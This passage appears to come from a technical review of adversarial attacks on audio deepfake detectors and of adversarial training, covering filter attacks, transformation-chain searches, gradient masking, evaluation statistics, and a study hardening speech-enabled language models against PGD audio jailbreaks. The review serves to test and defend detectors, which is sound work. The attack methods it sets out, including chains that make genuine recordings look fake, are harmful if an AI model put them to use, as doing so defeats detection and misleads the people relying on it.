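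Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) optimised filters against synthetic-speech detectors in *Malafide*, although Dettmer and colleagues believe that their own later study is the first of such filter attacks. The *Malafide* filter is a list of numbers, called taps, applied to the waveform. Panariello and colleagues learned one filter for each spoofing method on half of the clips and tested it on the other half. The table shows some of the resulting EERs for AASIST and RawNet2, another detector that works on raw waveforms.

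| Filter length (taps) | AASIST, filter learned on AASIST | RawNet2, filter learned on RawNet2 | RawNet2, filter learned on AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71% | 3.29% | 3.29% |
| 65 | 5.54% | 15.59% | 8.94% |
| 513 | 13.87% | 21.95% | 11.18% |
| 2,049 | 9.36% | 16.19% | 23.93% |
| 4,097 | 6.62% | 11.92% | 19.18% |

A long filter can reproduce a short one by setting its extra taps to zero, so the best long filter should be at least as strong as the best short one. Yet the filters learned directly on each detector got weaker beyond 513 taps. At 2,049 taps, the filter learned on AASIST damaged RawNet2 more than the one learned on RawNet2 itself. This may be partly because the search maximises the detector's average score on spoofs rather than the EER, but the search probably also missed stronger filters.

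The limit on the perturbation can also be based on what people can hear. A loud sound hides quieter sounds that are close to it in time and frequency. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, used this to attack programs that remove noise from speech. They calculated how loud a perturbation could be in each cell of the spectrogram before a listener would notice it, lowered that limit by 12 dB, and reduced the perturbation to fit within it after every PGD step. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then tried to tell attacked clips from the originals and were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same limit would work for an attack on a classifier.

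### Searching chains of transformations

A search over ordinary transformations needs only the detector's scores. *Proteus* automates what an analyst did by hand in *DeePen*. Its library has 35 types of transformation in 11 categories, including codecs, noise, reverberation, filtering and simulated internet calls. Each type comes in several settings (MP3 has five bitrates, for instance), for a total of about 110 variants.

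The order of the steps matters. If noise comes before a low-bitrate codec, the codec uses some of its bits on the noise and distorts the speech more. If the noise comes after the codec, it is only added to the compressed speech. But two fixed linear filters, such as a low-pass filter and a simple echo, give the same result in either order, so a tester can skip one of the orders.

The main search in *Proteus* is breadth-first, which means that it tries all the short chains before longer ones:

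1. Apply every variant to each clip and measure how far the detector's score moves from its score on the unaltered clip.
2. Keep the $K$ chains with the largest shifts.
3. Extend each of these with every compatible variant, rank the results, and repeat until the shifts stop growing.

Step 2 makes this a beam search, although the paper calls it exhaustive. A beam search can miss a chain whose first step does little damage until combined with the next. The reported run tried about 2,200 chains per clip, but there are nearly 12,000 possible pairs alone.

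Longer chains make the problem worse, since there are about 146 million possible chains of four. For these, *Proteus* proposes Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for the last transformation applied (or none yet) and a column for the next one, which gives $36 \times 35 = 1{,}260$ entries. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total further score shift available if transformation $a$ follows transformation $s$. After each step the program updates the entry:

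$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the score shift that the step produced, and the maximum is the highest estimate for what can follow. For example, if the old entry is 0.20, the step shifts the score by 0.30, the highest next entry is 0.25 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then the new entry is $0.20 + 0.1 \times (0.55 - 0.20) = 0.235$. When the program compares transformations, it adds a bonus to the entries of those it has seldom tried, and it picks the one with the highest total. A separate rule chooses the setting, such as the bitrate. The starting values come from the breadth-first search.

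Because each row of such a table covers only the last step, the table can record that noise works well before a codec, but not that a pair works well only after a particular third transformation. The paper gives no results for the Q-learning agent, whose evaluation was still under way.

### Quality gates

*Proteus* puts every chain through a quality gate before querying the detector, because selecting only for large score shifts would soon produce chains that turn speech into static. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribes the clip before and after the changes. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the original transcript) must be below 0.15, so a 20-word clip can have at most two errors. A second model turns each voice into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the two lists must be above 0.80, where 1 means they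 point in the same direction.

This gate checks the words and the voice but not whether the clip sounds natural, so a clip with obvious background noise can pass if Whisper still transcribes it correctly. The ViSQOL limit that Li and colleagues use is closer to a test of sound quality, but strong attacks can pass it too. Echo scored above 4 out of 5 at every delay they tried, yet the shortest delay cut one detector's accuracy from 98.7% to 55.8%.

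A gate that is itself a neural network becomes unreliable if the attacker optimises against it. Schwarzer and colleagues optimised an attack against learned quality measures, including Whisper's word error rate, and it found sounds that worsened the scores but left the speech intelligible. The risk is smaller in a search over preset transformations, but a few listeners should still check the chosen chains of transformations before the classifier is trained on them.

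Filter attacks also need a limit on how much they distort the audio. Panariello and colleagues fixed the central tap at 1 so that the filter would initially change the audio very little. Long filters still added audible reverberation and could distort the speech so much that it no longer passed as the target speaker's voice. Alavi set no perceptual limit on the test attack, so the error rates in that study may include errors caused by filters that a real attacker would reject.

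### What the Proteus run found

The run in *Proteus* used four genuine clips, four spoofs, and chains of two or three steps against Resemble AI's own detector. Of 17,405 candidate chains, the gate rejected 12,558 (72%) and passed 4,847.

The 100 largest score shifts were all on genuine speech. The detector's scores run from 0 (bona fide) to 1 (spoof), and the strongest two-step chain, reverberation followed by a codec, raised the score of a genuine clip by 0.99. The paper suggests that the processing leaves traces similar to the glitches of early speech synthesisers. Someone could use such a chain to make an authentic recording of themselves look fake and then deny what they said. The detector might also flag an honest caller on a poor line as fake.

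The 100 chains come from at most four recordings, so they aren't 100 independent results. They show that this detector can wrongly reject those recordings, but they are weak evidence that genuine speech is easier to attack in general. Ranking both classes together also hides the strongest attacks on spoofs. Training only on this top 100 would include no attack chosen for its effect on a spoof, so it is better to rank the two classes separately.

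One three-step chain applied room simulation, automatic gain control and MP3 compression, which shifted the score by 0.16, 0.13 and 0.51, respectively. The paper cites this as evidence that gain control made the signal more vulnerable to MP3 compression. But it doesn't report how much the score shifts when MP3 compression is applied to the same clip directly after room simulation, which is the comparison needed to check this.

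All three authors work for Resemble AI, the detector's maker. They withhold the settings of the successful chains, which protects the product but prevents outsiders from repeating the run. They also don't report the detector's accuracy after retraining.

A search can also look for new fake speech instead of altering existing clips. *FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, 2026) used a language model to write inputs for speech synthesisers, with only black-box access to the detector. The resulting spoofs raised detectors' miss rates by up to 94% compared with ordinary sampling and recent datasets, and training on them improved robustness by up to 41%. In a repeated cycle of attack and retraining, this kind of search would add new spoofs to the training data, while Proteus adds new ways of processing them.

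### Why random sampling underestimates the worst case

The simplest search draws a transformation and its strength at random. This takes little computation and works well as training augmentation, but it is a poor way to find the worst case. Suppose a detector scores 95% at nine strengths of a transformation and 50% at the tenth. A test that draws the strength at random gives an average score of 90.5%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth strength can use it every time and reduce the score to 50%.

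Taking the worst of several random draws helps, but it may require many draws. If 1% of the possible settings make the classifier mislabel a clip, 20 random draws miss all of them 82% of the time. It takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of finding one. For a transformation with one setting, such as pitch shift, testing evenly spaced values across the whole range is more reliable.

When an attack has many settings, random search is very unlikely to find the strongest version. Suppose an attacker can move each of 128 frequency bands in one of two directions, one of which raises the loss by 1 while the other lowers it by 1. The worst filter raises the loss by 128. A filter with random directions changes it by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 10,000 random filters would raise it by only about 44. The gradient, which PGD follows, gives the right direction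 for all 128 bands at once. Real classifiers are more complicated, but the same reasoning explains why PGD usually beat random search in the tests by Dettmer and colleagues.

Training on filters that adapted to the detector also worked better than training on random filters when Alavi tested detectors on In-the-Wild, a set of real-world recordings. Under a new filter attack computed against each detector, the EER was 37.2% for the standard detector, 36.7% after training on random filters, and 27.8% after training on adaptive ones. Random filters helped more on recordings similar to the training data, where they cut the EER under attack from 14.0% to 8.7%.

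Uddin and colleagues also drew the settings at random when they trained four detectors on attacked clips. They report one result per detector and dataset, without breaking it down by attack or strength, so their figures can't show the worst case.

### Recomputing the attacks

A perturbation computed for the old weights is only a transfer attack on the retrained classifier, so the tester has to compute a new one. When Schwarzer and colleagues transferred perturbations between three versions of the same denoising program, the perturbations did far less damage than those computed directly on the target. A retrained classifier could therefore pass a test on stored perturbations without being any more robust.

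The attack should run for at least as many steps after retraining as before, and the tester should check that doubling the number of steps makes little difference to the result. If the attack learns one filter for many clips, the tester should measure that filter on clips that weren't used to learn it. Alavi learned each filter on 4,000 spoofs and, on the dataset closest to the training data, measured it on 10,000 others.

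Retraining can also change which signal-processing chain is the strongest, so the tester has to repeat that search as well.

### Checking for gradient masking

Retraining can make PGD fail without making the classifier robust. The gradients may stop pointing towards damaging perturbations even though those perturbations still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a detector first rounds every sample to one of 256 levels. A tiny change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Accuracy under PGD then equals clean accuracy, but an attacker who found the right change by another method could still fool the detector.

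In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients, which made them look more robust than they were. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The causes of masking were steps with no useful gradient (such as rounding), randomness inside the defence, and very deep computations in which gradients grow or shrink out of control.

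Each cause has its own remedy. For rounding, the attacker still rounds the clip but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left it unchanged. The same method should work against a detector that compresses every clip before scoring it, because a codec's output is close to its input. For a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For exploding or vanishing gradients, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables whose gradients do neither.

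Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM does more damage than PGD.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- The attack fails on some clips even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

These signs show that the search is weak, whatever the cause. Two of them appear in the results of Panariello and colleagues, where a transferred filter did more damage than one learned on the target, and longer filters did less damage than shorter ones. Nobody had trained those detectors against filters, so the attack may have needed better tuning.

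*Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) applies three of the checks to a speaker recognition system. Black-box attacks did less damage than white-box attacks, PGD did more damage than FGSM, and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the limit grew. Alavi made one check, comparing filters transferred from the standard detector with filters learned directly on each retrained detector. The transferred filters were weaker for all twelve training configurations.

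A classifier can fail such checks even if nobody trained it for robustness. One of the four denoisers that Schwarzer and colleagues attacked seemed much more robust than the others, but its gradients often had a norm of $10^{30}$ or more, which made the calculation unstable. An attack that doesn't use gradients might work better on it than theirs did.

A classifier can pass every check and still not be robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that a tester may be unable to tell whether a network masks its gradients, because the right attack may not have been found yet. The re-test should therefore include at least one attack that uses no gradients, such as a search over chains.

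### Held-out attacks, stronger settings and combinations

Some attack types, preferably a whole family, should stay out of training and out of every choice made during the loop. A detector trained on MP3 at one bitrate will probably do well on MP3 at another, but that result is weak evidence of how it handles neural codecs.

For detectors, some spoofing methods should also be left out of the training data. In Alavi's first study, the validation attack used only spoofing methods from the training data. The largest of three limits for the adaptive training filters scored best under that attack, but the two smaller limits did better on every test set. Adaptive filters did not beat random ones, contrary to the study's main prediction.

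Alavi noticed the pattern in the test results, so those results could not independently test it. A second study fixed its hypothesis and data in advance, trained five new models for each method, and attacked In-the-Wild recordings, which the first study had left out. This time adaptive filters performed best. Likewise, when attacks and retraining are repeated in a loop, once the trainer adds a held-out attack to the pool or uses it to choose a model, the next re-test needs a new held-out attack.

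The re-test should include stronger settings than the training did, since accuracy may drop quickly just past the training limit. It should also include pairs of the trained transformations, applied in both orders, because a detector trained on noise and on MP3 separately has had no training examples of noisy speech that has gone through MP3.

### Thresholds and classes

The tester should choose the decision threshold on clean validation clips and keep it for every attack. Suppose genuine clips score 0.8, spoofs score 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. If a noisy line lowers every score by 0.4, the EER is still zero because a threshold of 0.2 would separate the two classes. But the deployed detector, with its threshold still at 0.5, rejects every genuine caller. Li and colleagues report accuracy at the EER threshold, so this failure can be absent from their figures. Retraining may also shift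 the scores, so each retrained detector needs its own threshold, chosen by the same rule.

The re-test results should show the error rates for genuine clips and spoofs separately. With 100 clips of each, 90% accuracy could mean ten errors in each class, or 20 rejected genuine clips and no accepted spoofs. The *Proteus* run suggests that the difference between the two error rates can be large.

### How many clips and training runs?

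An accuracy measured on a sample of clips has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of clips. For 90% accuracy on 200 clips this is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 200} \approx 0.021$, or about 2 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 86% to 94%. A rise from 90% to 93% after retraining could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 clips, and half a point takes 3,600.

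Testing both classifiers on the same clips gives a more precise comparison, because only the clips on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose the retrained classifier, tested on 200 clips, corrects 10 of the old one's errors and makes 4 new ones. The gain is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9. If each classifier were tested on a separate sample of 200 clips, the standard error would be about 3.

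The formula fails when there are no errors, since it gives a standard error of zero. In that case, dividing 3 by the number of clips gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the true error rate. With no errors on 200 clips, the true rate could still be 1.5%.

Picking the worst of many attacks tends to make it look stronger than it is. If 20 attacks all leave the true accuracy at 90%, and the tester measures each on a separate set of 200 clips, the lowest result will be about 86% on average. Training on that attack and measuring again on new clips would then seem to gain about 4 points, even if the training had changed nothing. To avoid this bias, the tester can search for the attack on one set of clips and use another set to measure accuracy both before and after training. This is even more important when the search covers thousands of chains on eight clips.

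The clips also have to be independent, and 200 clips from five speakers contain less information than 200 clips from 200 speakers. A bootstrap interval can account for this. The tester draws speakers at random with replacement, computes the accuracy or EER on all their clips, repeats this many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Schwarzer and colleagues resampled both listeners and clips in their listening tests, because all the listeners had heard the same clips and a simpler method would have made the intervals too narrow.

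More clips don't reduce the variation between training runs. In Alavi's study, five runs of the standard detector had an average EER of 14.0% under attack on the dataset closest to the training data, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. One run before retraining and one run after it could therefore differ by several points by chance alone. Even the drop from 37.2% to 27.8% on In-the-Wild appeared in only four of five runs and wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.13$).

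## How much robustness has training against several audio attacks bought?

Adversarial training has made audio classifiers much harder to fool with the attacks used in training. Their robustness to stronger attacks is less certain, because many studies re-test with the same few attacks and run them for only a few steps. The loss in clean accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

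### Sampling attacks by recent loss

Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, attacked three synthetic-speech detectors and then trained one of them against a mixture of attacks. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with an L2 limit, and the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. They chose three settings for each attack after ten volunteers rated the sound quality. The weakest setting was imperceptible, while the other two added noticeable distortion but left the words and the speaker recognisable.

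They hardened LCNN, a small convolutional network that is common in this field. Adversarial training from scratch had trouble converging, so they fine-tuned a trained LCNN for ten epochs. At each step, the trainer draws one attack, or no attack, at random. Let $w_i$ be the probability of drawing option $i$. After a step with that option, the trainer updates the probabilities:

1. Set $w_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{5}\min(\mathrm{loss}_i, 1) + \frac{4}{5}w_i$.
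2. Divide all the probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Average each probability with a fixed target. The target is 1/3 for no attack, and the attacks share the other 2/3 equally.

The minimum in step 1 clips the loss, which stops one very large loss from having too much influence. A detector that guesses has a loss of about 0.69, so clipping affects only audio recordings that the detector gets confidently wrong. The factor of 4/5 is the momentum, which makes the probabilities change slowly. The averaging in step 3 keeps the probability of a clean recording from falling below 1/6, although it can drift away from its target of 1/3.

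Suppose there are three attacks and the probabilities start at their targets, 33% for using no attack and 22% for each attack. The trainer draws PGD and gets a loss of 3, which counts as 1. The update raises the probability of PGD to 27% and lowers the probability of using no attack to 31% and of each other attack to 21%.

Without the momentum and the targets, the same loss would raise PGD's share to 56% at once. If the trainer then drew PGD twice more and the loss on PGD stayed above 1, PGD's share would rise to 70% and then 77%, while the share of clean clips would fall to 10%. Most attacks produce high losses early in training, so the attack drawn most often may be the one the trainer happened to draw first. This explains why the simplified version did worse than choosing at random in the tests by Kawa and colleagues.

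Restoring the momentum made the method slightly better than random choice, and adding the targets clearly improved it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from protecting the share of clean clips. Checking this would require a version that keeps the clean share near a third and draws the attacks evenly, but the paper doesn't report one. Every training process also used the same random seed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results vary by chance.

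The table shows LCNN's EER under white-box attack before and after this training.

| Attack | Weakest setting, before | Weakest setting, after | Strongest setting, before | Strongest setting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.26% | 9.85% | 70.72% | 11.44% |
| PGD | 95.01% | 12.45% | 97.91% | 18.70% |
| FAB | 63.05% | 9.82% | 63.21% | 12.46% |

The average EER over all nine settings fell from 78.7% to 12.5%, but the clean EER rose from 2.3% to 8.8%, which Kawa and colleagues call "still satisfactory". A company that receives few attacks might disagree. If the EERs are treated as plain error rates, the hardened detector makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 9% of clips carry one of these white-box attacks. That threshold changes if accepting a spoof does much more harm than rejecting a genuine caller.

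The study doesn't test against any attack type left out of training, and its PGD attack takes only ten steps. An attacker who ran PGD for more steps, or used a method other than these three, might do better than the results in the table.

### When a weak attack seems to do more harm after training

Kawa and colleagues also computed attacks on the other two detectors, SpecRNet and RawNet3, and transferred those attacks to LCNN. SpecRNet is another small network, while RawNet3 is much larger and works on raw waveforms. Adversarial training lowered LCNN's average EER under the 18 transferred attacks only from 12.8% to 11.3%, and EER rose under nine of them. Under the strongest FAB attack computed on RawNet3, EER rose from 2.28% to 9.04%.

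Most of this apparent loss of robustness is a loss of clean accuracy. The last two columns below subtract the clean EER to give a rough measure of how much harm the attack itself does.

| Transferred attack | EER before | EER after | Added by the attack, before | Added by the attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB from RawNet3, strongest | 2.28% | 9.04% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| PGD from RawNet3, weakest | 3.22% | 8.76% | 0.95 | −0.06 |
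| FGSM from RawNet3, weakest | 6.80% | 9.94% | 4.53 | 1.12 |
| FAB from SpecRNet, weakest | 5.91% | 10.18% | 3.64 | 1.36 |
| PGD from SpecRNet, strongest | 29.08% | 14.34% | 26.81 | 5.52 |

The FAB attacks from RawNet3 had almost no effect on LCNN before or after training. LCNN now misjudges these clips more often because it misjudges unattacked clips more often. In six of the nine cases where the EER rose, the attack added less error than it did before training. The exceptions are the three FAB attacks from RawNet3, where the added error is about a fifth of a point.

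So these results are weak evidence that robustness to one attack reduces robustness to another. But they do show that a study should report error on both clean and attacked audio, because a reader who saw only the attacked figures might conclude that training had made LCNN easier to attack.

### An earlier result with almost no clean loss

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained two synthetic-speech detectors, SENet and VGG, against PGD. They trained each network first on clean clips, then only on attacked clips. Accuracy under attack rose from 48.3% to 92.4% for SENet and from 37.1% to 98.6% for VGG. Accuracy on clean clips fell by 0.22 points for SENet and didn't change for VGG.

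The test was easy in several ways. The spoofs came from the same kinds of speech synthesis as the training data, and the only attack was the one used in training. Wu and colleagues perturbed the spectrogram directly, whereas a real attacker has to produce a waveform whose spectrogram contains the perturbation. They also report only overall accuracy, although the dataset has far more spoofs than genuine clips.

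Smoothing the spectrogram is another defence, and it needs no retraining. Replacing each value with the mean of its neighbours raised accuracy under attack to 82.4% for SENet and 94.0% for VGG. However, the attacker in this test didn't know about the smoothing. An attacker who did could include it when computing the gradients.

### Training only on high frequencies

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, limited the training attack to the part of the spectrum where their detector was most vulnerable. They had found that RawNet3 depends heavily on high frequencies. When they filtered out low frequencies, it still recognised real speech well until the cutoff reached about 4 kHz, and fake speech until about 6 kHz. An attacker can change these high frequencies with little effect on what a listener hears.

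Their method, frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), works as follows:

1. A short-time Fourier transform splits the clip into magnitudes, which give the strength of each frequency, and phases, which give the position of each wave in its cycle.
2. PGD takes two steps to raise the loss, changing only the magnitudes between 4 and 8 kHz.
3. The inverse transform turns the altered magnitudes and original phases back into a waveform, which goes to the detector.
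4. The weight update uses the loss on the clean clip plus one tenth of the loss on the attacked clip.

The idea is to make the detector's high-frequency features harder to manipulate while leaving the low frequencies as they are. Removing the high frequencies would stop these attacks, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the remaining frequencies don't contain enough information for a good detector.

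They trained on DeepFakeVox-HQ, a dataset they built for the study, with about 690,000 real and 640,000 fake clips. The test set has about 3,000 of each. The fake clips in the reported tests come from seven sources absent from the training data, including commercial speech synthesisers and social media.

The abstract reports gains of 7.7% on clean clips and 29.3% on corrupted and attacked clips, compared with RawNet3 trained on the same data without augmentation or adversarial training. The new dataset gave a separate gain of 33% before any robust training. RawNet3 did better on the new test set than the other three detectors tested (RawNet2, RawGAT-ST and TE-ResNet).

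The 7.7% and 29.3% figures don't match the paper's tables. For example, the clean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises from 0.861 to 0.974, or 11.3 points. More importantly, the comparison with plain RawNet3 combines the effects of F-SAT and random augmentation, which the next table separates. Each figure in that table is the mean of the accuracies on real and fake speech, so a detector that labels every clip real scores 50%.

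| Training of RawNet3 | Clean | Corrupted | Waveform attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 86% | 75% | 51% | 44% |
| Augmentation | 96% | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| Augmentation and standard adversarial training | 89% | 83% | 50% | 41% |
| Augmentation and F-SAT | 97% | 89% | 89% | 92% |

Augmentation alone produces almost all of the gain on clean clips and most of the gain on corrupted ones. F-SAT adds a further 1 point on clean clips and 3 on corrupted ones. It helps most against optimised attacks, adding 19 points for attacks on the waveform and 32 for attacks on the frequencies.

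Standard adversarial training on waveform attacks surprisingly left the detector weaker against those attacks than augmentation alone did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform attacks disrupt too many useful features at once. But Kawa and colleagues also trained against waveform attacks, and their training worked well on LCNN. Standard adversarial training may therefore have needed different settings, or to start from a model already trained on clean audio. If so, the comparison exaggerates F-SAT's advantage.

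The attacks in the table are weak. Each takes two steps, and each step covers 40% of the allowed change. Starting from the original clip, PGD therefore can't even reach the limit. An appendix gives results for five steps:

| Attack | Augmentation, 2 steps | Augmentation, 5 steps | F-SAT, 2 steps | F-SAT, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70% | 38% | 89% | 74% |
| Frequencies from 0 to 8 kHz | 41% | 11% | 87% | 67% |
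| Frequencies from 4 to 8 kHz | 67% | 36% | 96% | 95% |

F-SAT's advantage over augmentation is even larger with five steps, so the gain in robustness looks real. But accuracy falls to 67% when the attacker can use the whole spectrum, while attacks inside the trained band barely work. The 92% in the earlier table is an average over four frequency ranges, two of which lie entirely inside that band.

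F-SAT's accuracy was still falling quickly between two and five attack steps, so more steps might lower it further. In contrast, *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) tested a speaker recognition model trained with ten-step PGD and found that its accuracy was about 48% under ten steps and 45% under twenty, then fell very slowly. Ten steps were therefore nearly enough to measure that model's robustness to PGD.

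The choice of frequency band also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained on attacks across the whole spectrum, accuracy on clean fake speech was 81.8%, compared with 96.4% for the 4–8 kHz band. They seem to have compared the bands on the same test set as in their main results, which would make the chosen band look slightly better than it is.

F-SAT also takes longer to train. In the paper's experiments, fifteen epochs took 8 days, compared with 4.5 for standard adversarial training and 2 without adversarial training. Protecting the high frequencies is also of little use if a recording has lost them. Aliasing (here, resampling a clip to a lower rate and back) did the most damage of the ordinary corruptions, and low-pass filters were also among the worst.

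### Training on filters

Alavi measured how training for robustness affected error on clean audio across several datasets, and chose the main comparison in advance. Training on worst-case filters cut the EER under filter attack from 14.0% to 6.9%, a reduction of 7.1 points (95% interval 4.5 to 10.2). The EER under attack fell in all five training runs. The EER on clean audio rose on every dataset, as the table shows.

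The table also includes one of the study's other configurations, which trains on random filters with the smallest limit. It omits the worst-case version's extra loss term, which penalises differences between the network's internal representations of a clip and its filtered copy.

| Test | Standard detector | Random filters | Worst-case filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter attack | 14.0% | 7.8% | 6.9% |
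| Clean, same dataset as training | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Clean, phone and internet calls | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Clean, unseen codecs | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Clean, In-the-Wild | 11.0% | 10.0% | 14.8% |

The random filters seem to give most of the robustness with almost none of the drawbacks. But this configuration looked the best of the twelve trained with filters, so luck probably contributed to its result. Alavi also didn't attack it on In-the-Wild, where random filters with the extra loss term gave almost no protection.

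Worst-case filters have their clearest advantage here. Across all ten training runs with the extra loss term, they gave an EER under attack of 28.7%, compared with 36.7% for random filters, a difference of 8 points (95% interval 4.8 to 10.6). At 28.7%, the detector still gets more than one clip in four wrong.

A longer attack also raises the error rate here. When Alavi tripled the number of attack steps to 4,500 in two of the runs, the EER rose from 32.3% to 36.1% for worst-case filters and from 38.8% to 41.8% for random ones. The gap between the methods narrowed only slightly, so the comparison is more reliable than the error rates.

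A detector could also resist this attack by rejecting all filtered audio, because the attacker filters only spoofs. To test this, Alavi applied the attack filter to genuine speech too. The EER was 24.7% after worst-case training and 25.5% after random training, so the worst-case detector wasn't relying on that shortcut. But the 8-point gap between the two training methods shrank to less than 1 point. Worst-case training may mainly stop the filter from shifting the detector's scores, and do little to help the detector tell filtered genuine speech from filtered spoofs.

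Alavi also tested a few detectors against a non-linear filter attack that none had trained on, using spoofing methods absent from training. The EER was 57.2% for the standard detector, 35.0% after training on random filters and 29.9% after training on worst-case filters with the same limit. These figures come from three training runs per method and use the ordinary stopping rule. When the stopping rule also counted unseen spoofing methods, the standard detector's EER was 20.8% without any filter training.

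### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

*Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) trained several environmental sound classifiers on FGSM attacks, which lowered their clean accuracy by 6.9 to 29.1 points. Attackers then needed perturbations with norms 1.4 to 2.9 times as large. That increase lowers the SNR by about 3 to 9 dB, which makes an attack easier to hear.

With no limit on the size of the perturbation, attacks still fooled the trained networks more than 90% of the time. This rate is a poor measure of the defence, because an attacker with no limit can replace a dog bark with a siren. The increase in the perturbation needed to fool the networks is more useful.

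Lu and colleagues, by contrast, report that their training made audio classifiers robust without reducing clean accuracy. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the attack. Robustness improved further on UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city sounds, when they also trained on clips made by cutting and joining pairs of recordings.

The type of attack may explain part of the disagreement. Training on FGSM may only mask the gradients, since a network can learn to resist the attack's single step. Training on one-step attacks can also be unstable. A speech detector in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) had an EER of 0.95% after ordinary training, 1.02% after training with one-step attacks and 0.87% after training with five-step attacks.

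The limit on the size of the attack's changes during training probably also matters, because a network trained to ignore larger changes must ignore more of the details that separate the classes. The two environmental-sound studies therefore don't directly contradict each other. To compare the accuracy lost in each, one would need to train the same networks on the same sounds with both attacks, at several matching SNRs.

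An easy clean test can also hide the harm that hardening does to a detector. The detectors of Wu and colleagues were at least 99.97% accurate before hardening, on test clips that closely resembled the training clips. A detector can lose some useful features and still do well on such a test. The loss is easier to see on harder recordings. In Alavi's study, worst-case filters raised the clean EER by 2.1 points on the training dataset's own test clips and by 3.8 points on In-the-Wild.

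Defences that process the input instead of retraining the classifier can worsen performance on clean audio even more. Kayhan and Yan tested several that add noise to every clip before the detector scores it. The noise is meant to drown out the attack, but it also distorts ordinary speech. It raised AASIST's clean EER from 1.17% to between 9.8% and 14.4%, and that of another detector, Res-TSSDNet, to above 21%.

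### Speech-enabled language models

Adversarial training has also helped language models that take spoken questions. These models produce text instead of choosing a class, so researchers usually measure how often they reply safely to harmful requests. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) trained two such models to refuse harmful questions even when PGD had altered the audio to get an answer. The training alternated between 4 hours of attacked harmful questions and up to 150 hours of ordinary ones.

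Under a 50-step white-box attack, the larger model gave safe replies 71.2% of the time after adversarial training, 48.5% after ordinary safety training on unattacked questions, and 12.1% with no safety training. The best adversarially trained version of the smaller model gave safe replies 33.3% of the time, compared with 7.6% after ordinary safety training.

The results depended heavily on the amount of ordinary data, and adversarial training with the wrong mixture can leave a model worse off than ordinary safety training does. The larger model scored 71.2% with 150 hours of ordinary data but only 18.2% with 25 hours, well below its score after ordinary safety training. The smaller model did best with 50 hours.

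These percentages come from only 66 test questions, and another language model judged the replies. When Alexos and colleagues compared its judgments with human ones, they found it had flagged only 65% of the unsafe replies. If it missed the same share in every test and never flagged a safe reply, the larger model's true score would still be higher with adversarial training (about 56%) than with ordinary safety training (21%), but the adversarially trained model would be much less safe than its reported score indicates.

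Without an attack, the larger model gave safe replies to all 66 harmful questions, up from 97.0% after ordinary safety training. This score isn't equivalent to clean accuracy, because a model that refused every question would also get 100%. The study doesn't report how often the hardened models refuse harmless questions, so the main drawback of this training is unmeasured.

### Results after each round

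All these studies compare a model before and after training, so they cover at most one round of the loop. *DeePen* likewise reports one retraining for each attack. A limited search found no study that runs several full rounds on an audio classifier and reports the results of each.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) ran such rounds on images of handwritten digits, which a network called the generator produces. In each round, the generator trains for 5,000 steps to fool the current classifier and then produces 80,000 attacked images. The classifier trains 30 times on these images and those from earlier rounds. The generator then returns to its original state so that it can find different weaknesses in the next round.

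An audio version could replace the generator with a search over filters or chains of transformations. It would need to report the results of each round, because comparing only the first and last classifiers can't show whether the gains had levelled off or old weaknesses had returned between those rounds.

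## Does training on background noise, or on any single perturbation, weaken a classifier elsewhere?

Training a classifier on background noise, or on any other single perturbation, usually doesn't weaken it much against others. In the most detailed measurements available, a fake-speech detector trained on one perturbation did about as well as before under most others, and sometimes much better. But many kinds of training, including training on background noise, lowered accuracy on autotuned speech in one of two test sets. Training that stopped the detector from rejecting altered genuine speech also often made it accept more altered fakes, a loss that doesn't show up in average accuracy.

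The measurements come from *DeePen*, in which Müller and colleagues attack existing detectors and then retrain one of them on each attack separately.

### Seventeen attacks on existing detectors

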